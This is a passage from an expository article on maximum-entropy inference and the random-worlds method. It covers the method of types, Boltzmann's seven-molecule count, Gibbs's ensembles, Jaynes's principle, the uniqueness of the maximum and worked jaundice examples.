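The factor $h(N)$ cancels. The numerator on the right is a polynomial and the denominator is an exponential, so the ratio tends to zero however small the gap $H_1 - H_2$ is.

For every large $N$, this argument needs a suitable high-entropy vector whose entries are multiples of $1/N$. Such a vector exists because the constraints only have to hold within the tolerances. Grove and colleagues found this step "surprisingly difficult" to prove for their full range of constraints, which includes nonlinear ones, and used tools from algebraic geometry.

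In the jaundice example, the entropy is 0.9433 with half the population jaundiced and 0.9376 with three quarters jaundiced, a gap of only 0.0057. We can use the textbook bounds for four kinds to see how large $N$ must be for this gap to outweigh the polynomial factors. One factor of $(N+1)^4$ allows for the number of vectors and another for the uncertainty in each count, for a total of $(N+1)^8$.

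| $N$ | Exponential factor from the gap | Polynomial factor $(N+1)^8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | $10^{16}$ |
| 1,000 | 300 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10,000 | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 100,000 | $10^{248}$ | $10^{40}$ |

The exponential factor overtakes the polynomial factor at about $N = 13{,}300$. Doubling $N$ doubles the logarithm of the exponential factor but adds only about 5.5 to that of the polynomial factor.

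The polynomial factor is a worst-case bound, and the actual counts separate at much smaller populations than it suggests. Worlds where half the people are jaundiced outnumber those where three quarters are by a factor of only 1.18 when there are 20 people, but by about 320 when there are 1,000. A later section covers exact rates and error bounds.

### The method of types

Information theorists call this counting argument the *method of types*. They study sequences of $N$ symbols from an alphabet of $K$ letters, such as messages or data files. An assignment is such a sequence if we list each individual's kind in order from 1 to $N$. They call a sequence's proportion vector its *type*, and the set of all sequences that share a type a *type class*.

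Csiszár (1998), in *The Method of Types*, bases the method on two facts. The number of types grows more slowly than any exponential in $N$, and sequences of the same type are equally probable if the symbols are drawn independently from one distribution. He traces these ideas to Sanov and Hoeffding in probability theory and, before them, to Boltzmann in physics, but credits his own research group, with János Körner and Katalin Marton as the key coworkers, with turning them into a general method. He adds that sharper bounds from Stirling's approximation are "seldom needed". Recent papers such as *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) still state the size of a type class only up to polynomial factors.

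The method extends the count to worlds of unequal weight. Suppose that each individual independently belongs to kind $i$ with probability $q_i$. The total probability of the worlds with vector $u$ is then, up to polynomial factors,

$$e^{-N D(u \| q)}, \qquad D(u \| q) = \sum_i u_i \ln \frac{u_i}{q_i}.$$

The quantity $D$ is the *relative entropy* of $u$ with respect to $q$, which is zero when $u = q$ and positive otherwise. If every $q_i$ equals $1/K$, then $D(u \| q) = \ln K - H(u)$, so the vector with the largest entropy has the smallest relative entropy and we recover the original count.

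When worlds are weighted unequally, the largest type class need not be the most probable. Suppose each of 100 people independently has a 10% chance of jaundice. More assignments have 50 jaundiced people than any other number, but $D$ is 0.51 for those proportions, so their total probability is roughly $e^{-51}$. The most probable number of jaundiced people is 10. The maximum-entropy answer therefore depends on the substantive assumption that all worlds have equal weight.

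Information theorists mainly use the method to find how quickly the probability of an error falls as messages get longer. They split the sequences that cause an error by type and bound the probability of each part. Because there are few types, the most probable part determines the exponential rate at which the total probability of error falls. According to Csiszár, the first proofs of such rates for noisy channels, in the 1960s, used analytic techniques that "gave little insight".

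Data compression is another application. Cover and Thomas describe a code, due to Csiszár and Körner, that numbers all the sequences of length $N$ whose types have entropy below a chosen limit of $R$ bits. Each number takes about $NR$ bits. For any source of independent symbols with entropy below $R$, the probability of error tends to zero as $N$ grows, and the code's designer doesn't need to know how often the source produces each symbol.

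The method is harder to apply when individuals differ by a continuous measurement, such as temperature, because there is no longer a finite list of kinds. *A Toolbox for Refined Information-Theoretic Analyses with Applications* (2024) extends it to such cases by measuring the volume of a type class instead of counting its members.

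## The same count in the physics of gases

The formula for counting worlds comes from nineteenth-century attempts to explain heat by the motion of molecules. A gas contains too many molecules to track individually, so physicists asked what share of them moves at each velocity. They first found the answer by reasoning about symmetry and collisions, and later by counting.

### Maxwell's law of molecular speeds

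James Clerk Maxwell published the answer in 1860. A molecule's velocity has three components, $v_x$, $v_y$ and $v_z$, one for each direction in space. The share of molecules with a given velocity is proportional to

$$f(v) = A\,e^{-(v_x^2 + v_y^2 + v_z^2)/B},$$

where $A$ makes the shares add up to one and $B$ is proportional to the absolute temperature.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004) sets out two arguments Maxwell gave for this law. In the first, from 1860, he required that no direction be special and that the three components of velocity be independent. The function $f$ must then be a product of three functions, one for each component, and must depend only on the sum of the three squares. It must therefore be an exponential of that sum, because only exponentials turn sums into products.

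In 1867 he replaced these requirements with a more natural one, that collisions should leave the distribution unchanged. He assumed that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are unrelated, so the number of such pairs is proportional to $f(v_1)f(v_2)$. If a collision changes the velocities to $v_1'$ and $v_2'$, the reverse collision happens equally often when

$$f(v_1)\,f(v_2) = f(v_1')\,f(v_2').$$

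Maxwell's law satisfies this equation because the product depends only on the sum of the squared speeds. A collision between molecules of equal mass conserves energy, and therefore conserves that sum.

Maxwell did not count arrangements in either argument. The philosopher Maudlin makes the same point in lecture slides on the velocity distribution, saying that Maxwell did not measure how much of the space of possible states each distribution of velocities takes up.

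### Boltzmann's seven molecules

Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the count in 1877, after an objection from his former teacher Josef Loschmidt. Boltzmann had claimed to prove that a gas always moves towards Maxwell's distribution. Loschmidt pointed out that the laws of mechanics allow every motion to run backwards, so some gases must move away from that distribution. Boltzmann replied by comparing the gas to a lottery, in which "every single quintet is as improbable as the quintet 12345". A uniform state of the gas is likely only because far more arrangements are uniform than not.

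Boltzmann turned this reply into a calculation in his 1877 paper, which Sharp and Matschinsky (2015) put into English in *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper*. He assumed that each molecule's energy is a whole number of small units. He admitted that no realistic mechanical model behaves this way, and planned to let the unit shrink to zero at the end. A *complexion* gives the energy of every individual molecule, so it is a world without names. A *state distribution* gives only how many molecules have each energy, which is the same information as a proportion vector.

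His example has seven molecules sharing seven units of energy. He wrote each state distribution as a string of digits, one digit per molecule, in increasing order. There are 15 such distributions and 1,716 complexions. Six of the 15 are:

| State distribution | Complexions |
|---|---|
| 0000007 | 7 |
| 0000016 | 42 |
| 0001123 | 420 |
| 0001222 | 140 |
| 0011122 | 210 |
| 1111111 | 1 |

The most likely distribution, 0001123, has 420 complexions, or 24% of the total. Sharing the energy equally gives only one complexion, because exchanging molecules of equal energy changes nothing. Spreading the molecules over more energy levels, as far as the total energy allows, tends to give more complexions.

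Boltzmann also described the calculation as a draw from an urn. The urn holds an unlimited supply of paper slips, with equal numbers marked 0 to 7. We draw seven slips, one for each molecule, and repeat this many times, discarding every set that does not add up to seven. Of the $8^7 = 2{,}097{,}152$ possible sequences, 1,716 add up to seven, and these are all equally probable. The random-worlds method similarly discards worlds that violate the constraints.

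The fixed total energy is a linear constraint. If $u_s$ is the share of molecules with $s$ units of energy, then

$$0\,u_0 + 1\,u_1 + 2\,u_2 + \cdots = \frac{\text{total energy}}{\text{number of molecules}},$$

which equals 1 in the example. The constraint needs no tolerance here, because energy comes in whole units and the total is a whole number.

### Why the shares fall exponentially with energy

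Let $w_s$ be the number of molecules with $s$ units of energy, out of $n$ molecules sharing $\lambda$ units. Boltzmann looked for the values of $w_s$ that maximize the number of complexions,

$$\frac{n!}{w_0!\,w_1!\,w_2!\cdots}.$$

He used calculus, but a small exchange of energy leads to the same result. Take two molecules with $s$ units each and move one unit from one to the other, so that they now have $s-1$ and $s+1$. Neither the number of molecules nor the total energy changes, but the number of complexions is multiplied by

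$$\frac{w_s\,(w_s - 1)}{(w_{s-1}+1)\,(w_{s+1}+1)}.$$

At the maximum this factor cannot exceed 1, and neither can the factor for the reverse exchange. When the numbers are large, both conditions hold only if $w_s^2 \approx w_{s-1}w_{s+1}$, or

$$\frac{w_{s+1}}{w_s} \approx \frac{w_s}{w_{s-1}}.$$

Each extra unit of energy therefore reduces the number of molecules by the same factor $x$, which gives $w_s = w_0 x^s$. The two totals determine the factor:

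$$x = \frac{\lambda}{n + \lambda}.$$

With an average of one unit per molecule, $x$ is one half. Half the molecules then have no energy, a quarter have one unit, an eighth have two, and so on.

The formula works surprisingly well even for seven molecules. With each molecule limited to seven units of energy, Boltzmann calculated 3.45 molecules with no energy, 1.76 with one unit, 0.89 with two and 0.46 with three. Rounding gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which leaves one molecule and three units of energy. Giving that molecule the three units produces 0001123, the distribution with the most complexions.

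To return to a real gas, let $\varepsilon$ be the size of one unit and $\mu$ the average energy of a molecule. Then $\lambda/n = \mu/\varepsilon$, and as the unit shrinks,

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon/\mu} \approx e^{-\varepsilon/\mu}, \qquad w_s \propto e^{-s\varepsilon/\mu}.$$

The number of molecules at each energy level falls exponentially with the energy $s\varepsilon$. Sharp and Matschinsky stress how general this derivation is. It requires only that molecules can exchange energy, whereas earlier work by Maxwell and Boltzmann relied on the mechanics of collisions.

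### Which arrangements should have equal weight

The exponential law gives the wrong molecular speeds if the slips in the urn cover equal intervals of energy. Boltzmann found that such slips give the right speeds for disks moving in a plane, but not for spheres moving in space. For spheres, the slips must cover equal intervals of each of the three velocity components. The kinds are then small cells of velocity, and the most numerous distribution puts

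$$w_{\text{cell}} \propto e^{-h(v_x^2 + v_y^2 + v_z^2)}$$

molecules in each cell, where the total energy determines $h$. This is Maxwell's law.

Boltzmann tried another rule, which assigns each unit of energy to a randomly chosen molecule. For seven molecules and seven units there are $7^7 = 823{,}543$ equally probable assignments. The most likely state distribution becomes 0011122, which accounts for 32% of them, while 0001123 drops to 21%. Boltzmann rejected this rule because it doesn't lead to thermal equilibrium, although it also treats its cases alike and may look just as natural.

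He chose velocity cells because of a theorem of mechanics now named after Joseph Liouville. As the states in a small region of positions and velocities evolve, the region may change shape, but its volume stays the same. Equal volumes therefore remain equal at all times, which is not true of equal intervals of energy for molecules moving in space.

Boltzmann called the logarithm of the largest number of complexions, leaving out constants, the *permutability measure*. For the velocity cells it is

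$$-\sum_{\text{cells}} w_{\text{cell}} \ln w_{\text{cell}},$$

which has the same form as the entropy of a distribution over kinds. For a gas in equilibrium, he showed that two thirds of this measure equals the entropy that Rudolf Clausius had defined from heat and temperature, up to an additive constant.

Boltzmann understated how limited the argument is. He hoped to apply it to dense gases and even solids, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument assigns each molecule an energy that depends only on the molecule's own cell. This works only if the molecules exert no forces on one another at a distance, as in an ideal gas.

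### Gibbs's two ensembles

In *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics*, Gibbs (1902) studied probabilities for the state of a whole system. He imagined a great many independent copies of the system, in various states, and called the collection an *ensemble*. The probability of a state is the share of the copies in that state.

In the *microcanonical* ensemble, every copy has the same energy. For the seven molecules, each of the 1,716 complexions with seven units has probability 1/1,716. In the *canonical* ensemble, the energy varies from copy to copy, and the logarithm of a state's probability falls in proportion to its energy:

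$$\ln p_i = \frac{\psi - E_i}{\Theta}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the energy of state $i$, $\Theta$ acts as the temperature, and $\psi$ is set so that the probabilities add up to one. If the total energy of the seven molecules is seven units on *average*, each complexion with a total of $E$ units has probability $(1/2)^{7+E}$. The total is exactly seven in only 10.5% of the copies.

Gibbs called $\ln p_i$ the *index of probability*. He proved that the canonical ensemble has a lower average index than any other ensemble with the same average energy. The average index is $\sum p_i \ln p_i$, which is minus the entropy, so the canonical ensemble has the largest entropy of all ensembles with that average energy.

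The proof is short. Let $q_i = p_i e^{\Delta_i}$ be the probabilities in another ensemble with the same average energy. Since $\ln p_i$ is a constant minus a multiple of the energy, its average is the same in both ensembles. The difference between the two average indices is therefore

$$\sum_i q_i \ln q_i - \sum_i p_i \ln p_i = \sum_i q_i \Delta_i = \sum_i p_i\left(\Delta_i e^{\Delta_i} - e^{\Delta_i} + 1\right).$$

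The last step adds $\sum p_i - \sum p_i e^{\Delta_i}$, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The expression in brackets is zero when $\Delta_i = 0$ and positive otherwise, so any other ensemble has a higher average index.

Gibbs extended the theorem from energy to any list of quantities with fixed averages. The extended theorem applies to the doctor's 80% because that constraint fixes the average of its coefficients (0.2, −0.8 and 0) over the population at zero.

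### Why the two ensembles agree for large systems

In the canonical ensemble, the energies of the copies cluster around the average as the system grows. Gibbs showed that the typical squared deviation, relative to the squared average, is roughly inversely proportional to the number of ways the system can move. With an average of one unit per molecule, the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{2n}$ units, which is 53% of the average for seven molecules and 0.14% for a million. Gibbs concluded that, for the quantities of gas in an experiment, the canonical ensemble would look to a human observer as if every copy had the same energy.

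The two ensembles also give nearly the same probabilities for the energy of one molecule. In the microcanonical ensemble, we find them by counting the complexions in which that molecule has a given energy. In the canonical ensemble, they come from the maximum-entropy distribution with an average energy of one unit.

| Energy of one particular molecule | Share of complexions, 7 molecules | Share of complexions, 100 molecules | Maximum entropy |
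|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The theorem about degrees of belief states the same kind of agreement between a count and a maximum-entropy distribution.

Boltzmann had proved a version of this result in 1868. He gave equal weight to all states of a system with a fixed energy, derived the distribution of one molecule's momentum, and showed that it approaches Maxwell's law as the number of molecules grows. Gibbs stated more generally that any very small part of a large system with fixed energy behaves as if it belonged to a canonical ensemble.

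The entropies agree too, if we divide them by the number of molecules. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* gives this as the reason physicists can replace Boltzmann's awkward count with Gibbs's easier formula. In the example, the logarithm of the number of complexions is 1.06 per molecule for seven molecules and 1.35 for 100, while the maximum-entropy value is $2\ln 2$, or 1.39. This agreement fails for some random networks.

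### Who deserves the credit

Grove and colleagues trace their theorem to Maxwell and Gibbs but omit Boltzmann, who is an obvious person to credit because he did the counting. Crediting Gibbs is fair, since he proved the minimum property and explained why the two ensembles look alike in large systems. Crediting Maxwell is harder to defend, because he derived his law from symmetry and collisions.

Maxwell deserves some credit for the broader approach. He introduced probability into the theory of gases, and in 1879 he reinterpreted Boltzmann's 1868 result in terms of an ensemble. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, credits Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs with developing the theory of gases into statistical mechanics. Gibbs named Clausius, Maxwell and Boltzmann as the principal founders, and thought the explicit use of ensembles perhaps began with an 1871 paper by Boltzmann.

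### Jaynes turns the result into a rule

Gibbs gave little justification for choosing the canonical ensemble. He called it the simplest case conceivable because independent parts of a canonical system are themselves canonical. He also avoided hypotheses about what matter is made of. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes offered a justification that did not depend on physics.

Jaynes drew on Claude Shannon, who had proposed entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty in his theory of communication. Shannon showed that his formula is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three conditions:

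- The measure changes continuously with the probabilities.
- It increases with the number of options when all of them are equally probable.
- It gives the same total when we split a choice into stages and weight each later stage by the probability of reaching it.

The jaundice example illustrates the last condition. Suppose half the population has jaundice. Learning whether someone has jaundice resolves an uncertainty of 0.693. If they do, learning whether they also have hepatitis resolves another 0.500, but this second step is needed only half the time. The total is $0.693 + 0.5 \times 0.500 = 0.943$, which is the entropy of the distribution (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) over the three possible kinds.

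According to Wikipedia's *Principle of maximum entropy*, Jaynes argued in two papers that the entropy of statistical mechanics and Shannon's entropy are the same concept. On this view, statistical mechanics is one application of the principle of maximum entropy, a general method of inference. If all we know about a gas is its average energy, the principle gives Gibbs's canonical ensemble.

Gibbs started with the exponential distribution and proved that it has the lowest average index. Jaynes reversed the order, starting with maximum entropy and deriving the exponential distribution. His rule doesn't require molecules or a large population, so it can apply to patients or to a single throw of a die. He later returned to counting with a theorem on how sharply the possibilities concentrate.

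The change also affects what a wrong prediction means. If a gas doesn't follow Maxwell's law, a physical hypothesis about it is false, but if a maximum-entropy distribution disagrees with a survey, Jaynes could reply that the distribution correctly represented the information available before the survey added to it.

### Molecules and patients compared

Grove and colleagues point out that their kinds can correspond to the quantum states of particles. The other parts of the two theories also match:

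| | A gas | A population of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Molecules | Patients |
| Kinds | Energy levels, or small cells of position and velocity | Combinations of yes/no properties |
| World | A complexion | A kind for each patient, and a reference for each name |
| Proportion vector | The share of molecules in each level or cell | The share of patients of each kind |
| Constraint | Total energy | Stated percentages |
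| Reason for equal weights | The laws of motion, and agreement with experiment | No information favours one world over another |

The constraint on an isolated gas's total energy comes from the conservation of energy, whereas the doctor's 80% comes from observation. The kinds of patient are fixed from the start, but Boltzmann's kinds are cells, which he made ever smaller. He therefore had to assume that even a tiny cell contains very many molecules.

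According to Grove and colleagues, the most specific difference concerns names. The doctor wants to know about Eric, while the properties of a single particle are generally considered well outside statistical mechanics. Boltzmann's 1868 calculation is a partial exception, since it gives probabilities for one molecule. But he had no special information about that molecule, and any other would have had the same probabilities. The doctor may know that Eric is a child with jaundice, and wants a belief that takes this into account.

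Physicists rarely have or need such information about a molecule. Pressure and temperature depend on how the molecules are distributed, and swapping two identical molecules changes neither. Gibbs wrote that thermodynamics describes how large systems appear to "beings who have not the fineness of perception" to notice single particles.

The reasons for equal weights differ more deeply. Liouville's theorem shows that if every state of an isolated gas starts with equal weight, the motion of the molecules keeps the weights equal, but it does not show that they must start equal. To close this gap, Boltzmann considered what physicists now call the *ergodic hypothesis*, that the gas eventually passes through every state consistent with its energy. Equal weights would then be the only ones that stay constant over time.

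Boltzmann himself doubted the hypothesis, and in a note in his copy of the 1868 paper he called the point unproven. In 1913 Artur Rosenthal and Michel Plancherel proved that the literal hypothesis is false for realistic gases. A weaker version, in which the gas comes arbitrarily close to every state, is possible but doesn't imply equal weights. So even in physics, mechanics alone does not fully justify equal weights. Experiment also supports them, since they lead to laws that gases obey.

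The doctor has neither kind of support. No law of motion carries a population through every combination of jaundice and hepatitis, giving each combination its due share of time. Equal weights also imply that more than half of people have jaundice, but a survey of any ordinary town would find very few who do.

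## Why there is exactly one maximum, and what it looks like

The theorem requires a unique distribution of greatest entropy. In general there might be none, or several might tie, but there is always exactly one when the constraints are linear and consistent.

### A maximum exists

By a standard theorem of analysis, a continuous function has a maximum on any closed, bounded and non-empty set of vectors with finitely many entries. Entropy is continuous, even where a probability is zero, because $x \ln x$ tends to 0 as $x$ does. The solution set is bounded because every probability lies between 0 and 1, and it is non-empty if the constraints are consistent.

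A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Equations and inequalities with "at most" or "at least" keep the solution set closed, but a strict inequality may not. If the doctor knows only that fewer than 30% of people have jaundice, entropy rises towards 0.611 as the share approaches 30%, but no permitted share reaches that value. Grove and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the missing boundary points to the solution set.

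The theorem also needs a finite list of kinds. Wilhelm points out that a countably infinite list, such as the whole numbers, has no uniform distribution. Entropy on such a list has no maximum even without constraints.

### Only one distribution reaches it

The function $-x \ln x$ has second derivative $-1/x$, which is negative for every positive $x$. Its graph therefore bends downwards, so its value halfway between two different points is greater than the average of its values at those points. Entropy is a sum of such terms, so it has the same property, called *strict concavity*.

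Suppose two different distributions in the solution set tie for the greatest entropy. The solution set is convex, so the distribution halfway between them also satisfies the constraints. Entropy is strictly concave, so this midpoint has more entropy than either of them, which contradicts the assumption.

In the jaundice example, mixing two distributions equally gives a distribution whose entropy is higher than the average of theirs. The distributions with 10% and 90% jaundiced have entropies of 0.38 and 0.78, which average 0.58. The distribution halfway between them, with 50% jaundiced, has an entropy of 0.94.

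Each part of the argument depends on a different feature of the constraints:

| Property of the solution set | What guarantees it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 | None |
| Closed | Equations, "at most" and "at least" | "Fewer than 30% have jaundice" |
| Non-empty | Consistent constraints | The doctor's two facts plus "90% have hepatitis" |
| Convex | Linear constraints, all of which must hold | "At most 30% or at least 70% have jaundice" |

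Only uniqueness needs convexity. Without it a maximum still exists, but several distributions may share it.

### No needless zeros

The maximum-entropy distribution gives a kind probability zero only if every distribution in the solution set does. This is because the slope of $-x \ln x$, which is $-\ln x - 1$, grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero.

To prove this, suppose that $\mu^*$ gives some kind probability zero while another solution $v$ gives it a positive probability $v_1$. Move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $\mu^*$ to $v$. By convexity, the new distribution also satisfies the constraints. The kind now has probability $\varepsilon v_1$ and contributes

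$$-\varepsilon v_1 \ln(\varepsilon v_1) = \varepsilon v_1 \left( \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{v_1} \right)$$

to the entropy. Any other kind that rises from zero also adds to it. The kinds that already had positive probability may reduce the entropy, but by no more than a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ eventually exceeds any fixed number, so the gain outweighs the loss and the entropy rises. But $\mu^*$ already had the greatest entropy, so it cannot have given the kind probability zero.

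For example, if everyone has jaundice and 80% of them have hepatitis, the entropy is 0.5004. If one person in a thousand has neither condition, and 80% of those with jaundice still have hepatitis, the entropy rises to 0.5078. The contribution from variation among people with jaundice falls by only 0.0005, while the division into people with and without jaundice adds 0.0079.

The theorem's requirement $\mu^*(C) > 0$ therefore fails only when every solution gives $C$ probability zero. So a belief conditional on $C$ has a value whenever at least one solution gives $C$ positive probability.

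Constraints can force a probability to be zero even when none of them states this. Wilhelm (2024), in *Probabilistic Inferences Under Maximum Entropy for Description Logics*, gives an example with two properties, where three statements assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to three of the four kinds. These add up to one, so the fourth kind must have probability zero. Wilhelm adds such implied zeros to the information as explicit facts, which leaves the solution set unchanged. A kind must have probability zero exactly when the largest probability the constraints allow it is zero. Finding that largest probability is a linear programming problem, for which efficient algorithms exist, although there is one unknown for each kind.

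### One factor for each constraint

After removing the kinds whose probability must be zero, we can find the form of $\mu^*$ with calculus. Write the constraints as

$$\sum_i a_{mi}\, u_i = 0, \qquad m = 1, \ldots, n,$$

where $a_{mi}$ is the coefficient of kind $i$ in constraint $m$. For $\Pr(B \mid C) = r$, the coefficients are $1 - r$, $-r$ and 0, as before.

Every remaining kind has positive probability in $\mu^*$, so we can move a little way from $\mu^*$ in any direction that respects the constraints. At a maximum, the entropy must have zero slope in all these directions. The method of Lagrange multipliers expresses this by subtracting a multiple of each constraint from the entropy:

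$$H(u) - \lambda_0\Big(\sum_i u_i - 1\Big) - \sum_{m=1}^{n} \lambda_m \sum_i a_{mi}\, u_i.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to each $u_i$ must be zero:

$$-\ln u_i - 1 - \lambda_0 - \sum_{m=1}^{n} \lambda_m a_{mi} = 0.$$

Solving for $u_i$ and writing $\alpha_0 = e^{-1-\lambda_0}$ and $\alpha_m = e^{-\lambda_m}$, we get

$$u_i = \alpha_0 \prod_{m=1}^{n} \alpha_m^{a_{mi}}.$$

The constant $\alpha_0$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each constraint contributes one number $\alpha_m$, which affects a kind in one of three ways:

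| The kind has | Its probability gets the factor |
|---|---|
| $C$ and $B$ | $\alpha_m^{\,1-r}$ |
| $C$ but not $B$ | $\alpha_m^{\,-r}$ |
| Not $C$ | 1 |

If two kinds with $C$ differ only in $B$, and no other constraint treats them differently, the one with $B$ is $\alpha_m$ times as probable as the other. A constraint about $C$ contributes no factor to the probabilities of kinds without $C$, but it still changes them through $\alpha_0$.

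Conversely, any solution $u$ of this form must be $\mu^*$. The logarithm of $u_i$ is a constant plus multiples of the coefficients $a_{mi}$, and those coefficients average to zero under every solution. So $\ln u_i$ has the same average under $u$ as under any other solution $v$, which gives

$$H(u) - H(v) = \sum_i v_i \ln \frac{v_i}{u_i} = D(v \,\|\, u).$$

This relative entropy is positive unless $v = u$. The argument is essentially Gibbs's proof for the canonical ensemble.

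The factors need not be unique. Wilhelm illustrates this with a knowledge base that contains the same information twice in different words. If the doctor writes down both "80% of jaundiced people have hepatitis" and "80% of jaundiced people have hepatitis and jaundice", the two factors always appear multiplied together. Only their product affects the distribution, so infinitely many choices of factors give the same distribution.

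**Zeros.** The universal statement "Everyone with hepatitis has jaundice" has coefficient −1 for "hepatitis alone" and 0 for every other kind, so its factor would have to be infinite to give "hepatitis alone" probability zero. We therefore removed such kinds first. The product formula then holds for the remaining kinds, and the universal statement needs no factor.

**Intervals.** If $\mu^*$ lies strictly inside an interval constraint, that constraint has no effect and its factor is 1. Otherwise $\mu^*$ lies at one end of the interval, and the constraint acts as an equation with that value. Suppose the doctor knows only that between 75% and 85% of jaundiced people have hepatitis. Entropy is higher when the split is closer to even, so the belief that a jaundiced Eric has hepatitis is 0.75, the end closest to 50%, rather than the midpoint, 0.80.

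### How common jaundice is

Only three kinds remain in the jaundice example, with probabilities $0.8j$, $0.2j$ and $1 - j$. Shannon's rule for choices made in stages lets us write their entropy in a simpler form. Let $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ be the entropy of a choice between two outcomes. Then

$$H = h(j) + j\,h(0.8).$$

The slope of $h(j)$ is $\ln\frac{1-j}{j}$, so the maximum occurs where

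$$\ln\frac{1-j}{j} + h(0.8) = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{j}{1-j} = e^{h(0.8)} \approx 1.65.$$

This gives $j = 1.65/2.65 \approx 0.623$, which is the degree of belief that an unexamined Eric has jaundice. The degree of belief that he has hepatitis is $0.8 \times 0.623 \approx 0.498$.

The product formula gives the same answer. Hepatitis with jaundice must be four times as probable as jaundice alone, so $\alpha = 4$. Before normalization, the three kinds have weights $4^{0.2} \approx 1.32$, $4^{-0.8} \approx 0.33$ and 1. Dividing by their sum of 2.65 gives probabilities of 0.498, 0.125 and 0.377.

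Without the 80% figure, the three kinds would be equally probable, and two thirds of people would have jaundice. The 80% figure lowers this fraction because a group that must split 80 to 20 can be arranged in fewer ways than one that may split evenly, so a large jaundiced group adds less to the count of worlds. Jaundiced people count as $e^{h(0.8)} \approx 1.65$ kinds instead of 2, while those without jaundice count as one.

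| Share of jaundiced people who have hepatitis | Effective number of jaundiced kinds | Share of people with jaundice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 66.7% |
| 80% | 1.65 | 62.3% |
| 90% | 1.38 | 58.1% |
| 99% | 1.06 | 51.4% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50.0% |

The last column doesn't depend on any data about how common jaundice is. If the doctor also dropped the fact that everyone with hepatitis has jaundice, all four kinds would be equally probable and the probability of jaundice would be 50%. Ruling out "hepatitis alone" raises it to 66.7% because that removes one of the two kinds without jaundice.

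### Blue eyes and independence

In the version of the example that Grove and colleagues solve, the 25% figure for blue eyes applies to everyone, so its factor $\beta$ multiplies each blue-eyed kind by $\beta^{0.75}$ and every other kind by $\beta^{-0.25}$. Each kind from the earlier example now splits into two in the ratio $\beta$ to 1. For a quarter of patients to have blue eyes, $\beta$ must be 1/3. Six kinds have positive probability:

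| | Blue eyes | Other eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice with hepatitis | 0.125 | 0.374 |
| Jaundice alone | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Neither | 0.094 | 0.283 |

In each row, a quarter of the probability belongs to blue-eyed patients. Eye colour is therefore independent of both hepatitis and jaundice, although no constraint requires it. This confirms the earlier figure of 0.2 for the belief that a jaundiced Eric has both hepatitis and blue eyes. (The introduction to their article gives 0.2 for "blue eyes and jaundice", which must be a slip, because the doctor already knows that Eric has jaundice.)

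This independence follows from the product formula. A constraint that mentions only eye colour contributes the same factor to every blue-eyed kind. A constraint that mentions only hepatitis and jaundice contributes the same factor to kinds that differ only in eye colour. The joint probability is therefore a factor that depends only on eye colour times one that depends only on the illness, so the two are independent.

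*Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) turns this into a general test. The test uses a graph with a point for each property and a link between two points if some constraint mentions both properties. If every path between two properties passes through a third, then the two are independent under $\mu^*$ once we know the third. Eye colour has no links, so it is independent of everything else. In the Clyde example, "20% of birds are black" links being a bird with being black, and the two are not independent.

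A chain of two constraints gives an example of a path. Suppose that 90% of patients with a rash have a fever and 90% of patients with a fever have an infection. How many patients with a rash have an infection? The only path from rash to infection passes through fever. Among rash patients with a fever, $\mu^*$ therefore gives infection its usual probability of 0.9. The constraints don't cover patients without a fever, so for them the probability is one half. The answer is

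$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86.$$

Wilhelm derives the formula $p_1 p_2 + \tfrac12(1 - p_1)$ for general probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ in place of the two 0.9s. The constraints alone would allow any value from 0 to 1, because patients with a rash may be a tiny, untypical fraction of those with a fever.

The factors in this example also show how constraints interact. The first factor is about 13, rather than the 9 that a ratio of 90 to 10 would suggest, because the infection constraint makes fever patients count as 1.38 kinds while patients without a fever still count as two. Keeping the ratio at 90 to 10 therefore requires a factor of $9 \times 2/1.38 \approx 13$.

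### Finding the factors

Few examples have a solution as simple as this, so in practice a computer approximates the factors. The usual approach replaces the original problem with its *dual*, a minimization problem over the factors. For any positive factors, add up the unnormalized weights of all the kinds:

$$Z(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n) = \sum_i \prod_{m=1}^{n} \alpha_m^{a_{mi}}.$$

The factors of $\mu^*$ minimize $Z$, because setting the derivative of $Z$ with respect to each factor to zero gives the constraints. As a function of the multipliers $\lambda_m$, $Z$ is a sum of exponentials and therefore convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

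For jaundice, $Z(\alpha) = \alpha^{0.2} + \alpha^{-0.8} + 1$. It equals 3 at $\alpha = 1$, 2.72 at $\alpha = 2$, 2.65 at $\alpha = 4$ and 2.71 at $\alpha = 8$. The logarithm of its minimum is the entropy of $\mu^*$, 0.974. At any other $\alpha$, $\log Z(\alpha)$ is an upper bound on the greatest entropy, and the entropy of any distribution in the solution set is a lower bound. An algorithm can compare the two bounds to tell how close it is to the maximum.

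*Iterative scaling* is an older method that adjusts the probabilities directly. Wilhelm traces it to a 1972 algorithm by Darroch and Ratcliff, which Finthammer, in *A Generalized Iterative Scaling Algorithm for Maximum Entropy Reasoning*, adapted to probabilistic conditionals. In the jaundice example it works as follows:

1. Give each of the three remaining kinds probability 1/3.
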